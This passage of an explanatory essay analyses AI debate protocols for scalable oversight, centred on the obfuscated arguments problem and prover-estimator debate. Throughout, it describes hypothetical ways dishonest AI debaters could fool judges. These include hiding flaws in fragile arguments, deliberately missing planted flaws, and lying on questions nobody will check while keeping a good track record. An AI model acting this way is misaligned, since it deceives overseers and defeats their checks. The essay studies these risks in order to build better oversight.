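- Completeness: suppose that an honest prover can answer every subclaim and that its arguments are ρ-stable, and that each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions. Then on all but a fraction 2γ of questions, the prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is.
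- Soundness: for any prover, some estimator can hold its average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions it answers correctly and η is a tolerance. The size of this estimator is at most proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η², where n is the length of the question.

With ρ = 4 and three splits, an honest prover earns at least 1/256 of a point. A prover that is right 80% of the time earns at most 80% of that, plus η.

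The two parts together limit how often a well-trained prover is wrong. Suppose each condition fails on at most 1% of questions, η is at most 1% of the honest reward, and training comes equally close to the best possible play. The prover then answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly.

The condition that the prover can answer every subclaim rules out making an argument stable just by rewriting the problem. Irving explained in a comment on his post with Brown-Cohen that one can rewrite a problem algebraically so that it always has plenty of independent evidence, which would make any argument stable, but the prover might then have no idea whether the new subclaims were true.

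Soundness requires neither condition. Even if a liar offers a fragile argument full of subclaims that nobody can answer, a good enough estimator will keep the liar from gaining by it. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as "required for usefulness, but not for safety".

The loss of usefulness is serious. Suppose an honest prover has a correct proof that needs all of its thousand steps, and the stakes are set for ρ = 4. The estimator can give the conclusion a 0% chance and each step a 99.9% chance, and say that exactly one step is false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing when the judge compares them. The prover then picks a step, the judge confirms it, and the prover gains 16 × 0.001 = 0.016 points. An honest prover with the drug trials would have earned a full point.

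The estimator has treated a valid proof the same way it treated the claim that RSA-2048 is prime. So prover-estimator debate in effect rejects true arguments that are unstable. It stays safe by rejecting answers that may be correct, and that both debaters may know are correct.

### What the guarantee costs

The proof does not include a practical estimate of the resources the protocol needs, but its formulas can be used to calculate a rough one. The calculation here is not the designers' own. It sets the unstated constants and n to 1, which understates the resources needed, and sets η to a tenth of the honest reward.

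Prover-estimator debate looks efficient if one counts only debates. Suppose each claim rests on five studies, all favourable, and a majority decides. Three of the studies must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 5/3. After ten splits (d = 10), the full argument has 5^10, or about ten million, end points. If just one of them is false, a critic guessing at random in an ordinary recursive debate would find it about once in ten million debates. The designers of prover-estimator debate say that training gets a useful signal after a number of debates proportional to ρ^d, which here is about 165.

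Honest provers can be distinguished from dishonest ones only if η is smaller than the honest reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). The estimator's work grows with 1/η², so each extra level multiplies it by roughly ρ², while the full argument grows by a factor of q.

| What each claim rests on | ρ | Growth of the full argument per level | Growth of the estimator's work per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five studies, all favourable, majority decides | 5/3 | 5 times | about 2.8 times |
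| Twelve studies, eight favourable, majority decides | 4 | 12 times | about 16 times |
| Five steps, all needed | 5 | 5 times | about 25 times |

On this bound, recursion saves work only if ρ is smaller than the square root of q. The twelve trials in the drug example don't meet that condition. Enough trials with the same two-thirds majority would meet it, because ρ would stay at 4 while q grew, but the factor 2^(3q) would rise from about 69 billion for twelve subclaims to about 10^89 for 99. The factor appears because the estimator in the proof keeps a separate probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.

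Even in the five favourable studies, the estimator saves no work in practice. With ten splits, the formula allows it about 10^14 steps, while the full argument it replaces has only ten million. The estimator takes fewer steps only when the full argument has more than about 10^30, and at that length neither is feasible.

The rules give no advantage when the argument is a plain conjunction, in which the conclusion needs every subclaim, however long the argument is. An estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion by dividing that doubt equally among the q subclaims, then dividing it by q again at the next level. To penalize such small errors enough, the rules have to multiply the stakes by q each time. The reward for honesty is then only 1/q^(d+1) of the final stake, no better than the chance of finding a single flaw by guessing. The estimator's work grows with the square of q^(d+1), so it exceeds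 the q^d steps of the full argument.

Barnes wrote in 2025 that the definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition allows these arguments in principle, but in a way that removes the reason for using recursion.

These figures are upper limits, and a trained estimator might do much better than the one in the proof. For example, with the ten ranges of possible factors, it only has to assign each range the same probability of containing the factor. The designers leave open whether an estimator must be large when ρ stays fixed. So far they have proved that a dishonest prover can be kept from profiting from obfuscation, but not that doing so takes little computation.

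### Barnes and Pfau on what it settles

Barnes said the technical work really impressed her, but that it should not be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also thought the paper's title, with the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", was a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked her why and suggested two possible reasons. Perhaps she already knew that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, in which case he thought the result should still change the minds of most people who knew about the problem. Or perhaps she thought that refuting a liar would take too much computation, so that proving a small enough estimator exists had little practical importance.

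Barnes answered that the protocol does not solve the examples from her original post. She had always thought of the problem as one of completeness. In the post, she asked how to tell some honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and did not deny that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

The 2020 post supports her view, and it had already made an exception for robust arguments. Prover-estimator debate stops the dishonest argument about RSA-2048, but it does not reward an honest debater whose proof that the primality test works depends on every step being correct. The honest physics arguments, which contain thirty or more claims, have the same problem if one wrong claim can overturn them.

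Pfau still has a point about soundness. A judge who ignores suspicious arguments has to decide which ones are suspicious, and may throw out robust arguments along with fragile ones. Under the new rules, nobody has to make that decision. A liar who presents a fragile argument as robust cannot expect to gain, while an honest prover with a stable argument gets its reward. How useful this is depends on how often true claims have stable arguments.

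His second suggestion, which Barnes's reply did not address, was that refuting a liar might take too much computation. The estimate of the computation required gives this some support. If a real estimator needed close to as much computation as the proof allows, a developer would do better to have the prover write out the full argument. An experiment measuring how large an estimator must be to compete with a prover of a given size would help settle this.

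### Whether it fails gracefully

A method degrades gracefully if a small failure of its assumptions makes its answers only slightly less accurate, or makes it answer slightly fewer questions. A method that doesn't degrade gracefully may go from reliable to badly wrong without warning.

Prover-estimator debate handles a shortage of stable arguments fairly well, because the bound on wrong answers grows in proportion to the share of questions that fail the conditions. If each condition fails on 2% of questions instead of 1%, the bound rises from 5% to 10%, provided that the tolerance and the training errors grow no faster. The safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* needs bounds of this kind for low-stakes work.

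The developer can also get some warning from the prover's average reward. If the estimator is good enough for the soundness bound to hold, and η is 1% of the honest reward, a prover that earns 95% of the honest reward must be right at least 94% of the time. If the average were much lower, the developer would know not to rely on the answers.

But it's impossible to tell from the average alone which answers are wrong. The published rules require the prover to answer yes or no to every question, so it can't decline when it has no stable argument. A developer who wants it to abstain on such questions has to add a way of recognising them. The proof also gives no assurance about a single irreversible decision.

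A weak estimator is more dangerous. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the honest reward is about 0.004 of the final stake. If the estimator's mistakes let a dishonest prover gain an average of 0.01 of that stake, lying can earn a prover more than twice the reward of honesty. The developer could then take the prover's high average reward as a sign that training had succeeded.

The safety case depends on both models playing close to their best, but its evidence that training can achieve this is weak. Debate is a game in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Computers can quickly solve simple games of this kind when all the possible moves fit in a table, but debates are far too large for that. The safety case also warns that training could take impractically long, for example because a model may struggle to turn what it has learned from data into step-by-step arguments.

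Biased judges can cause a similar failure because the final stake is the largest, at 256 times the opening prize in the same three-split debate. If the prover can find a kind of claim on which the judge's verdicts are on average half a percentage point too favourable, and the estimator gives the true probability, the prover gains 1.28 times the opening prize, which is more than it would earn for a correct answer.

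Charlie Steiner pointed out that the estimator may still lose points if it predicts the judge's biased verdict instead of the truth. If the judge's opinions are inconsistent, the prover can choose subclaims that expose the inconsistency. The estimator must then either contradict itself or disagree with the judge, and it loses points in both cases.

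## Whether true claims usually have short and stable arguments

Prover-estimator debate protects people from obfuscated arguments by giving very little reward to true claims that have only fragile arguments. If honest debaters can nearly always find a short argument that survives small errors, developers lose little by insisting on such arguments and treating the occasional claim without one as unproven. But if most important claims need long chains of steps, developers who follow the same rule lose most of what debate was meant to provide.

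Barnes and Christiano doubted in 2020 that most important decisions had short and stable arguments. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes listed among the main hopes for debate that "there's usually a sufficiently compact and stable honest argument" for anything the debaters know, and that exceptions such as translation might be rare. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that their work does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments, and nobody has measured how many do.

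### A chain of thirty steps and a vote of nine

If an argument needs thirty independent steps and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them are correct is 74%. If a critic persuades the judge that each step is only 96% likely, the judge's estimate falls to 29%.

Now suppose the answer rests on nine independent pieces of evidence, each of which points the right way 80% of the time, and the judge goes with the majority. The judge is right whenever at least five of the nine point the right way:

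P(correct) = Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(9−k) ≈ 0.98

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k pieces out of nine. If the critic shows that each piece is right only 70% of the time, the majority is still right 90% of the time.

The vote is also harder to fake. A liar who says all nine pieces favour a false answer must misreport at least five of them, so checking one at random exposes the lie at least five times in nine. In the chain, one false step is enough to reach a false answer, and a random check finds that step one time in thirty.

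### Why shortness and stability trade off

Barnes argued that an honest argument needs a combination of stability and compactness, and that more of one can make up for less of the other. The important factor is how quickly evidence about who is lying accumulates as the debaters explore the tree of subclaims.

Li and colleagues give a way to calculate this. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round, favouring those the conclusion depends on most. If Alice's claim is false, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the stability of the split, a measure of how far small errors in the subclaims can move the conclusion. After d rounds, the probability that he has reached a false subclaim the judge can check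 is at least 1/ρ^d.

| Argument | End points | Chance that one debate exposes a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, all needed | 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 1,000 steps, all needed | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two levels, each claim resting on 99 papers, two-thirds favourable | 9,801 | about 1 in 16 |
| Ten levels of the same kind | about 10^20 | about 1 in a million |

A fragile proof of twenty steps is therefore about as easy to check as a robust argument with nearly ten thousand end points. But even robust arguments become hard to check when they are many levels deep.

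Shortness and stability conflict because debaters usually make an argument more stable by adding evidence, which lengthens it, and shorten it by making the conclusion depend more on each remaining step. For example, explaining the physicist's two-step argument about floating ice to a layperson adds levels, and when ρ is 4, each extra level divides the chance of exposing a lie by four.

When an argument is robust enough, checking it can take very little work, even without an honest opponent. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) let a checker return an AI model to an earlier saved state before each new question, so that the model can't fit its answers to what the checker has already asked. They tested this on computations that relied on the judgements of a simple image classifier. The checker typically looked up about 76 judgements, though the largest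 computation used 67 million. But the method works only if the result would still hold despite errors in a small fraction of the judgements, and the test used only computations with that property.

### Making an argument stable with independent evidence

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues described a general way to make an argument stable, based on the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Von Neumann proposed running several copies of an unreliable part and taking the majority of their outputs. A debater can likewise support each human judgement in an argument with several independent pieces of evidence and go with what the majority of them support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that with enough such evidence, any argument that people could check in full has a stable version.

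The amount of evidence needed for each step grows slowly as the chain gets longer. For a chain of 1,000 steps to be right 99% of the time, each step can be wrong only about once in 100,000 times. If each piece of evidence is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of 41 independent pieces is accurate enough, but finding that many independent pieces for every step may be difficult.

Someone also has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Suppose the nine pieces in the earlier example are studies that all used the same instrument, and there is a 15% chance that the instrument was faulty and made all nine wrong. If it was working, each study is right 94% of the time. Overall, each study is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right 85% of the time instead of 98%. A judge who knew only how reliable each study was could not tell whether the studies were independent or shared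 a source of error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that people cannot establish that evidence is independent by asking more questions of the same kind, because they have to know something about how the evidence came about. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. The debaters could debate that too, but the claim of independence would then need its own stable argument. A mistake about independence is also more serious than a lack of stability, because it can make a false answer win.

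The proof also relied on the 2025 definition of stability, which did not cover all the linked errors that a dishonest estimator can exploit. Suppose each of 1,000 necessary steps has nine favourable pieces of evidence. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step fails because five of its nine pieces are wrong, and that each step is equally likely to be the one that fails. The estimator's probability that any given piece is right is then off by only 1 in 1,800, yet it gives the conclusion no chance of being true.

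So voting on each step doesn't make a long chain stable under the corrected definition. Independent evidence still helps if each piece bears directly on the conclusion. When every piece is favourable and the majority decides, ρ stays below 2 no matter how many pieces there are.

### Proofs and code

The claim that a mathematical proof is correct, when true, is the clearest case of a true claim without a stable argument, because its truth depends on every step of the proof. Mathematicians can often support the theorem in other ways, such as by testing special cases or finding a second proof, but this does not show that the first proof is correct.

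Evidence for a theorem may also be less independent than it looks. An honest debater could test whether RSA-2048 is prime with a hundred different starting numbers, but a dishonest one could reply that the tests all rely on Fermat's little theorem. For a better second line of evidence, the honest debater could run the test on a thousand small numbers that anyone can confirm are prime by division, and show that they all pass. The judge would still have to accept that the test works the same way on a 617-digit number.

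Arguments about code are more stable because people can run it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that reviewers often struggle to find bugs by reading the code, but can often tell from its structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. No single test has to be conclusive if the tests together make it likely that the code works.

Whether random tests can support a stable argument depends on the claim. If a bug affects one input in 100, then 300 tests on random inputs will miss it about 5% of the time. If it affects one input in a million, they will almost certainly miss it, and random tests have practically no chance of finding a back door that opens only for one long password. A debater can therefore give a stable argument that code usually works, but seldom that it contains no back door. The tests may also all miss the same error, for instance if one model wrote both the code and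 the tests from the same wrong interpretation of the task.

Claims that something is absent are often fragile in this way. Guan and colleagues give the example of using hundreds of pages of records to decide which laws a company has broken. A single email may prove that the company broke a particular law, so the claim that it didn't depends on every page. But an AI opponent can read every page and point to such an email if it exists, so fragile arguments don't always allow obfuscation.

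### Literature reviews and forecasts

Literature reviews are the standard example of a stable argument, but their stability depends on the margin of support. If 90 of 99 papers support a claim, 41 of them must be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 2.2. If only 52 support it, three wrong papers are enough and ρ is about 17. Contested questions, which people most want help with, tend to have narrow margins.

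What the claim is about also matters. Counting the published trials is enough to establish whether most of them found that a drug works, even if the trials aren't independent. To conclude that the drug does work, the judge also has to accept that the published trials are a fair guide. They may not be if the same company paid for most of them or if journals rejected the trials that found no effect. That step can be the weakest in the argument, and counting more papers doesn't strengthen it.

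Some forecasts combine many rough estimates based on past frequencies, recent trends and the opinions of several experts. If a forecaster averages nine such estimates and one is wrong by 30 percentage points, the average is off by only about three as a result. This kind of argument is stable, although experts who read the same news may all make the same mistake.

Other forecasts depend on a chain of events. Suppose a new medicine has to clear five independent hurdles to reach the market by a given date. If it has a 90% chance of clearing each one, the forecast is 59%, but if the chance is 85%, the forecast falls to 44%. The medicine actually has to clear all five hurdles, so a debater can't remove any of them by finding a better argument. A forecaster's record on earlier questions gives the judge some independent evidence, but it is little help with unusual questions or ones whose answers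 won't be known for decades.

### Research advice and questions of taste

Jacob Pfau expects language models to continue to generalize from tasks with checkable answers to less clear-cut questions, such as which experiment to run next to test a debate protocol. He thinks debate's practical relevance depends on what resources it takes to make this generalization more reliable through debate training. To study how often stable arguments exist for such questions, he proposed a dataset of "proof advice" problems as a stand-in for research advice in general.

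Each problem asks whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the proof in the book, but the judge cannot. Suppose the question is whether the book proves Fermat's little theorem using Lagrange's theorem, a general result about the sizes of mathematical groups. The honest debater says it does, because this proof is very short once the reader knows about groups. The dishonest debater presents another correct proof, by induction, and says an author would prefer it because it needs less background.

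Both proofs are valid, so checking the steps doesn't help the judge. The debaters have to argue about which is clearer or more natural, and Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like. The honest debater could give several reasons, such as the proof's length, its elegance and how easily it generalizes, but they may all come from the same sense of taste.

The dataset would be useful because the book settles each question, so researchers could measure how often judges reach the right answer and compare this with how often they guess it without a debate. If honest debaters usually won, research taste would be easier to defend in a debate than it seems. Real research advice is harder to study because there is usually no book that settles whether it is right. UK AISI has also asked researchers to build a dataset of debate questions that probe the obfuscated arguments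 problem.

### Whether the honest side argued badly

The physics debates seem to show that true claims often need long, fragile arguments, but Barnes later suggested that the honest side may have used the wrong tactics. The puzzle about three icebergs gives this some support. One claim in the honest argument would probably have lost the debate, partly because the debater had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. A debater with more practice might have avoided this mistake.

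The rules may also have encouraged fragile arguments. In the argument trees that Barnes and Christiano published, the subclaims under an answer together had to imply it. For the question about ice melting in a glass, this favours a complete account of the forces over three separate reasons for the answer, such as a calculation of the displaced water, the result for a simpler block of ice, and an experiment with a real glass. If the three reasons are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

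But the researchers wanted judges to exceed 90% accuracy, and the three reasons would have to be simple enough for a layperson to assess. The first two reasons rely on the same idea about displacement, so they are not fully independent. The glass of water is the best evidence because it does not depend on the theory, but few research questions have an experiment that easy. Barnes's suggestion therefore weakens the evidence from the physics debates but does not show that better arguments were available. Researchers could test it by repeating the debates with trained debaters who are allowed to combine separate lines of evidence.

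### What machine-checked proofs change

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, some of them far too long for people to read, in languages that let a computer program check every step. Fragility hardly matters for these proofs, because the program applies fixed rules and doesn't have a 1% chance of misjudging each step. A proof of a million steps is therefore about as trustworthy as a proof of thirty. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can usually do so by reading the theorem and its definitions, which are much shorter than the proof. Machine checking therefore removes many fragile mathematical arguments from the obfuscated arguments problem.

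Machine checking makes debate unnecessary for the arguments it can check. But the AI has to write out the whole proof, so machine checking gives no new reason to hope that debate could verify arguments too long for anyone to write.

Formal proof also doesn't help with claims that nobody can express formally. A program can prove that a factory will save money if wages, shipping costs and demand take certain values, but people still have to judge whether those values are realistic. If the conclusion depends on all of them being right, the proof doesn't make the argument any less fragile.

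Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in the social sciences. Researchers expect it to follow many rules that nobody wrote into the task, such as not searching through hundreds of subgroups and reporting only the most surprising result. If there is no real effect and the agent tests 100 independent subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one that looks significant. A program could confirm that every number in the resulting paper is correct, but the judge would still have to decide whether the agent had a good reason to look at the subgroup it reported.

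## Whether a judge can know when to distrust an argument

When an argument is long, fragile and outside formal mathematics, the judge has to decide whether to trust it after checking only a small part. One reply to the obfuscated arguments problem is that judges usually know something beforehand about which arguments tend to be sound.

### What fifty checks are worth

Suppose the conclusion of an argument needs all of its 10,000 steps. If the argument is obfuscated, exactly one step is false, and it could be any of them. The judge checks 50 steps at random and all of them are correct. An honest argument always passes this test, and an obfuscated one passes it 99.5% of the time. If the judge began with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

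P(honest | 50 correct steps) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.995) ≈ 0.501

The checks have raised the judge's confidence from 50% to 50.1%. Reaching 90% would take almost 8,900 checks. A judge who started at 95% or 5% would still be at about the same figure, so the verdict depends almost entirely on what the judge believed beforehand.

A critic who knows where to look can do much better than one who checks at random. Let s be the chance that the critic would find a flaw if there were one. If the critic finds nothing, the odds that the argument is honest rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

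| Chance that the critic would find a flaw (s) | Judge's confidence after the critic finds nothing, from even odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (the same as 50 random checks) | 50.1% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

The judge therefore needs to know how often arguments of this sort are sound, and how often critics find the flaw in the unsound ones. In her 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said she wanted a protocol that separates two situations. In the first, the debate follows the structure of the debaters' own understanding, so they could easily say which branch contained a flaw if there were one. In the second, they don't know which branch contains the flaw, or wouldn't know if there were one.

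It is difficult for a judge to know when to distrust an argument because a true argument has no flaw to find, so the protocol has to establish whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw if there were one. Barnes's example was the proof that a primality test works. Apart from its size, this proof differs from the factoring argument about RSA-2048 because the debaters can use mathematical concepts to check quickly whether a proposed step is right.

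### How exploitation changes the odds

A judge could estimate how often a kind of argument is sound by counting past cases. If 90 out of 100 long engineering arguments turned out to be sound, a judge who accepts all such arguments will be right 90% of the time, as long as debaters don't exploit this policy. But if training rewards debaters for whatever the judge accepts, those defending wrong answers will learn to write in the same style. If they add 300 unsound arguments, only 90 out of 400 are sound, and the judge's estimate should drop from 90% to 22.5%.

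The commenter who told Ngo that human reasoning might fail against a strong persuader gave an example from the early web. Search engines found omelet recipes by counting how often a page contained the word "omelet", which worked until people selling other things filled their pages with it.

Debaters can exploit a judge's beliefs about the subject in the same way. Carro and colleagues did not tell their debaters what the judges already believed, but debaters could learn common beliefs from the rewards they receive in training. Using several judges may help. When groups of people combined their verdicts by weighted voting, their accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it, but no way of combining AI judges' verdicts produced a significant gain.

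Prior knowledge is therefore most useful when it rests on something a dishonest debater can't easily imitate. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered the similar problem of how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether laypeople can reliably reach a better-justified judgement in such cases.

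When two copies of one model debate, the judge has even less evidence about which to trust. Both copies have the same credentials and the same incentive to win, and additional copies may only repeat the same mistakes. But developers can test a model far more thoroughly than a layperson can test an expert.

### The kind of argument

Sometimes the judge can tell from the kind of argument whether a critic should have found a flaw. A critic's failure to find one is good evidence for the proof of a primality test, but almost no evidence for a list of ranges said to contain no factor of a number such as RSA-2048.

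Other features of an argument are less helpful. Barnes and Christiano considered whether an obfuscated argument might stand out because it differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer, but an honest argument may differ too, since the debater may have to replace its own shortcuts with a longer argument that the judge can follow. A reader noticed that in one of their physics examples, the honest debater doubted every part of the false argument equally, as if it knew only that the conclusion was wrong. A judge can't treat this as a warning sign either, because a dishonest critic can spread its doubts evenly over a true argument.

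A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* hoped that researchers could identify when obfuscation is possible. The liar has to spread the chance of error over many steps, which is easy with factoring but may often be hard in ways that people can recognize. The commenter suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about a primality test to see what makes it difficult. Even in translation, which seems especially vulnerable, it might be hard to lie for long without self-contradiction.

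The reply was that mild forms of obfuscation are probably common. Suppose the task is to find the cheapest delivery route, and a debater offers the best one it found in an hour, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. The judge can give the opponent more time and see whether it finds a cheaper route. If the answer depends on who gets more time, the judge knows not to rely on it.

Factoring is different because a debater can do an enormous amount of work without producing any evidence of progress until it finds a factor. To rule out such cases, researchers would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with some other feature that a protocol could use. For now, knowing the kind of argument helps a judge in well-understood fields such as number theory, but it doesn't provide the general test Barnes wanted.

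### A debate about the argument itself

If the honest debater suspects obfuscation, it could ask for a second debate about whether anyone could find a flaw in its opponent's argument. A reader suggested this to Barnes, who agreed that it was the obvious next step.

The rules she had used already let debaters argue about whether subclaims supported an answer. But the subclaims of an obfuscated argument may support its conclusion even though one of them is false. The new debate would have to be about what the debaters could be expected to notice.

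The honest debater can sometimes settle this with an example. It could multiply two large primes and make the same argument about the product, dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains an actual factor. The judge would see that the argument looks just as convincing for a number that is certainly not prime. The dishonest debater has no such example to use against a valid proof that a primality test works.

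Barnes worried about cases in which the honest debater has nothing so clear to offer, because its suspicion rests on experience it can't convey to the judge. The dishonest debater can claim the opposite feeling. The second debate then ends like the first, with the two debaters reporting different levels of suspicion.

A debate about the argument therefore meets Barnes's target only when the debaters can explain why they would or wouldn't notice a flaw. If they can't, the judge can still test whether the debaters' suspicions tend to be right.

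### Problems with planted solutions

In Goldman's example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. You then know that the speaker couldn't have seen the cars, even though you didn't see them yourself.

The challenge proposed in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* tests a debater in a similar way:

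1. The critic gives a fresh copy of the defender an invented problem whose solution the critic already knows.
2. If the copy answers wrongly, the critic can move the debate to the invented problem and prove the right answer.
3. If the copy answers correctly, the critic has to choose a step in the original argument to dispute.

This works only if the critic can create problems with known solutions and the defender cannot distinguish them from the problems that come up in real debates.

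The critic can often create such a problem by choosing the solution first. Suppose a problem gives x and y and asks for a w such that h(x, w) = y, where h is a cryptographic hash function. The critic can pick x and w at random, calculate y, and present x and y as the problem. But the critic can't do this if the rules fix y in advance.

The researchers looked for a general condition under which critics could always plant a solution. One idea was to require that every question come up about as often as its opposite. The critic could then take any proposed solution, run the check, and ask whichever version of the question the solution satisfied. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. A computer can quickly tell whether a network has a route of at most a given length between two points. No known polynomial-time method can tell, for networks in general, whether there is a longer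 route that visits no point twice. The condition would therefore require debaters to solve problems that are too hard for them.

The fresh copy can also answer "I don't know", which doesn't prove that the defender was bluffing. When a commenter raised this, one of the researchers replied that repeated "I don't know" answers would count as evidence only if the invented problems were known to be about as hard for the defender as the real one. The researchers had not found a useful way to state that assumption mathematically and were already preparing a different protocol.

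A developer could also plant flaws instead of solutions. Suppose an honest defender says that the critic would have found any flaw in its argument. The developer inserts false steps into 40 known-sound arguments of the same kind, and fresh copies of the critic catch the flaws in 38. This puts s at about 95%. If the critic then finds nothing in the disputed argument, a judge who started at even odds should be about 95% confident that the argument is sound.

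This version comes closest to Barnes's target because it measures what the critic would notice. It still relies on planted flaws being similar to hidden ones, and a flaw that a developer inserts may be easier to find than one that a debater has learned to hide. A dishonest critic might also miss planted flaws on purpose, so that its failure to find a flaw in a true argument would seem to mean little. Developers could discourage this by rewarding the copies only for finding planted flaws.

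### Predictions

Ngo thought that debates would work much better if debaters could appeal to predictions. In his rough summary of intellectual history, people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, then made rapid progress once they also began testing their ideas.

Predictions are powerful because they test the conclusion directly. Suppose an outcome has a 90% chance if an answer is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If the outcome occurs, a judge who started at even odds should be 90% confident in the answer. A second, independent prediction of the same quality would raise this to almost 99% if it also came true. In the example with 10,000 steps, the judge would need almost 9,900 random checks to become that confident.

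A dishonest debater will prefer predictions that come true whichever answer is right. In a physics puzzle about which of two pipes squirts water farther, for example, it might predict that water will flow from both. The judge should therefore count only predictions on which the debaters disagree. The connection between the answer and the prediction must also be simple, or the dishonest debater can hide a flaw there instead.

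A judge can't learn from predictions whether the debaters could have found a flaw, so predictions don't meet Barnes's target, but they can make meeting it unnecessary. They are least useful when people most need to know the answer in advance. A company can test a pricing rule on a few customers for a week, but it can't give an AI permanent control of its data centres as an experiment.

### Track records

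A judge can also look at how often a debater was right about questions whose answers later became known. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use such records. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend each time and gave the students the correct answer after each conversation.

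The students did learn from this feedback, but a good record also made the model better able to deceive them. The last question was one they had been unsure about. When the model had been right four times and then argued for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of 24 students. When it had been right only half the time, it persuaded 71% of 21 students. Even a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of students on the last question, counting true and false answers together.

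In later experiments without feedback, a good record made the model no more persuasive than a bad one. Jones and colleagues point out that people often lack quick feedback in real life, because they ask AI systems about things they don't know and the results may come late or never.

A model that can tell which questions people will later check could build a good track record by answering those honestly while lying about the rest. A judge also can't use track records to tell which debater is lying when both are copies of the same model, since they share the same record.

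Records are more useful for judging kinds of argument than for judging debaters. Suppose critics failed to find a flaw in 200 arguments of a certain kind, and 190 of the conclusions later turned out to be right. The judge can then start with about 95% confidence in the conclusion of a new argument of that kind that has survived criticism. If debaters begin to exploit this trust on questions whose answers become known, the rate will fall and the judge can adjust. But the record can't reveal exploitation on questions that are never settled, so the judge has to assume that debaters behave the same way on those as on the others.

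### The price of distrusting every delicate argument

If a judge can't tell which fragile arguments to trust, the safe policy is to distrust all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept most of this limitation in prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues consider such a restriction natural, saying people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and would fail if any one of those judgements were wrong. The restriction also gives honest debaters a reason to look for sturdier evidence.

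The rule doesn't have to be absolute. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the developer sets the highest sensitivity, ρ, that an argument may have at each level. With three levels and a limit of 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of exposing it. Raising the limit to 20 allows more sensitive arguments but requires about 24,000 debates. For the argument in which all 10,000 steps are necessary, random selection would take about 30,000 debates, so checking every step would be less work.

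Whether people can safely distrust the remaining arguments depends on what they lose by rejecting a true answer. A researcher with many other proposals to try loses little, but a hospital deciding whether to change a treatment may harm patients by wrongly rejecting the change as well as by wrongly accepting it.

Even a partial version of Barnes's protocol could recover many of the true answers that a judge loses by distrusting every fragile argument. Suppose debaters offer 300 fragile arguments, of which 240 are sound and 60 contain a hidden flaw. A judge who distrusts them all loses 240 true answers. Now suppose the judge can identify a group of 150, with 120 sound and 30 flawed, in which the critic would find 95% of the flaws. If the judge accepts only the arguments in this group that survive criticism, the judge keeps 120 true answers and accepts one or two false ones. Accepting the other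 150 as well, where the critic finds nothing, would add 120 true answers and 30 false ones. Tests with planted flaws could give developers a first estimate of how many real arguments belong in each group.

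## How debate research has been directed since

After Barnes and Christiano discovered obfuscated arguments, researchers made different guesses about where they would matter most and chose their later work accordingly. Christiano turned to knowledge that models have but can't argue for. Theorists looked for debate rules they could prove things about, and others began training debaters to see what went wrong. Barnes wanted more debates between people, held to a higher standard than most studies use.

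### Christiano's turn to latent knowledge

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, which published the vault example. He bet that people will need a way to trust what models have learned even if debate works, so researchers should look for one directly. If someone finds such a way, obfuscated arguments will matter much less.

Researchers have mostly proposed methods and looked for cases where they fail. In one post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano gave one or two counterexamples that he thought would defeat each of several approaches other researchers had suggested. This standard suits someone who expects a capable model to search for the one case in which a method fails. It is less helpful to a developer who has to choose between imperfect methods, because it treats a method that fails once in a hundred cases the same as one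 that always fails.

By November 2026 Christiano was heading the Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks that no single current approach, presumably including his own, has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

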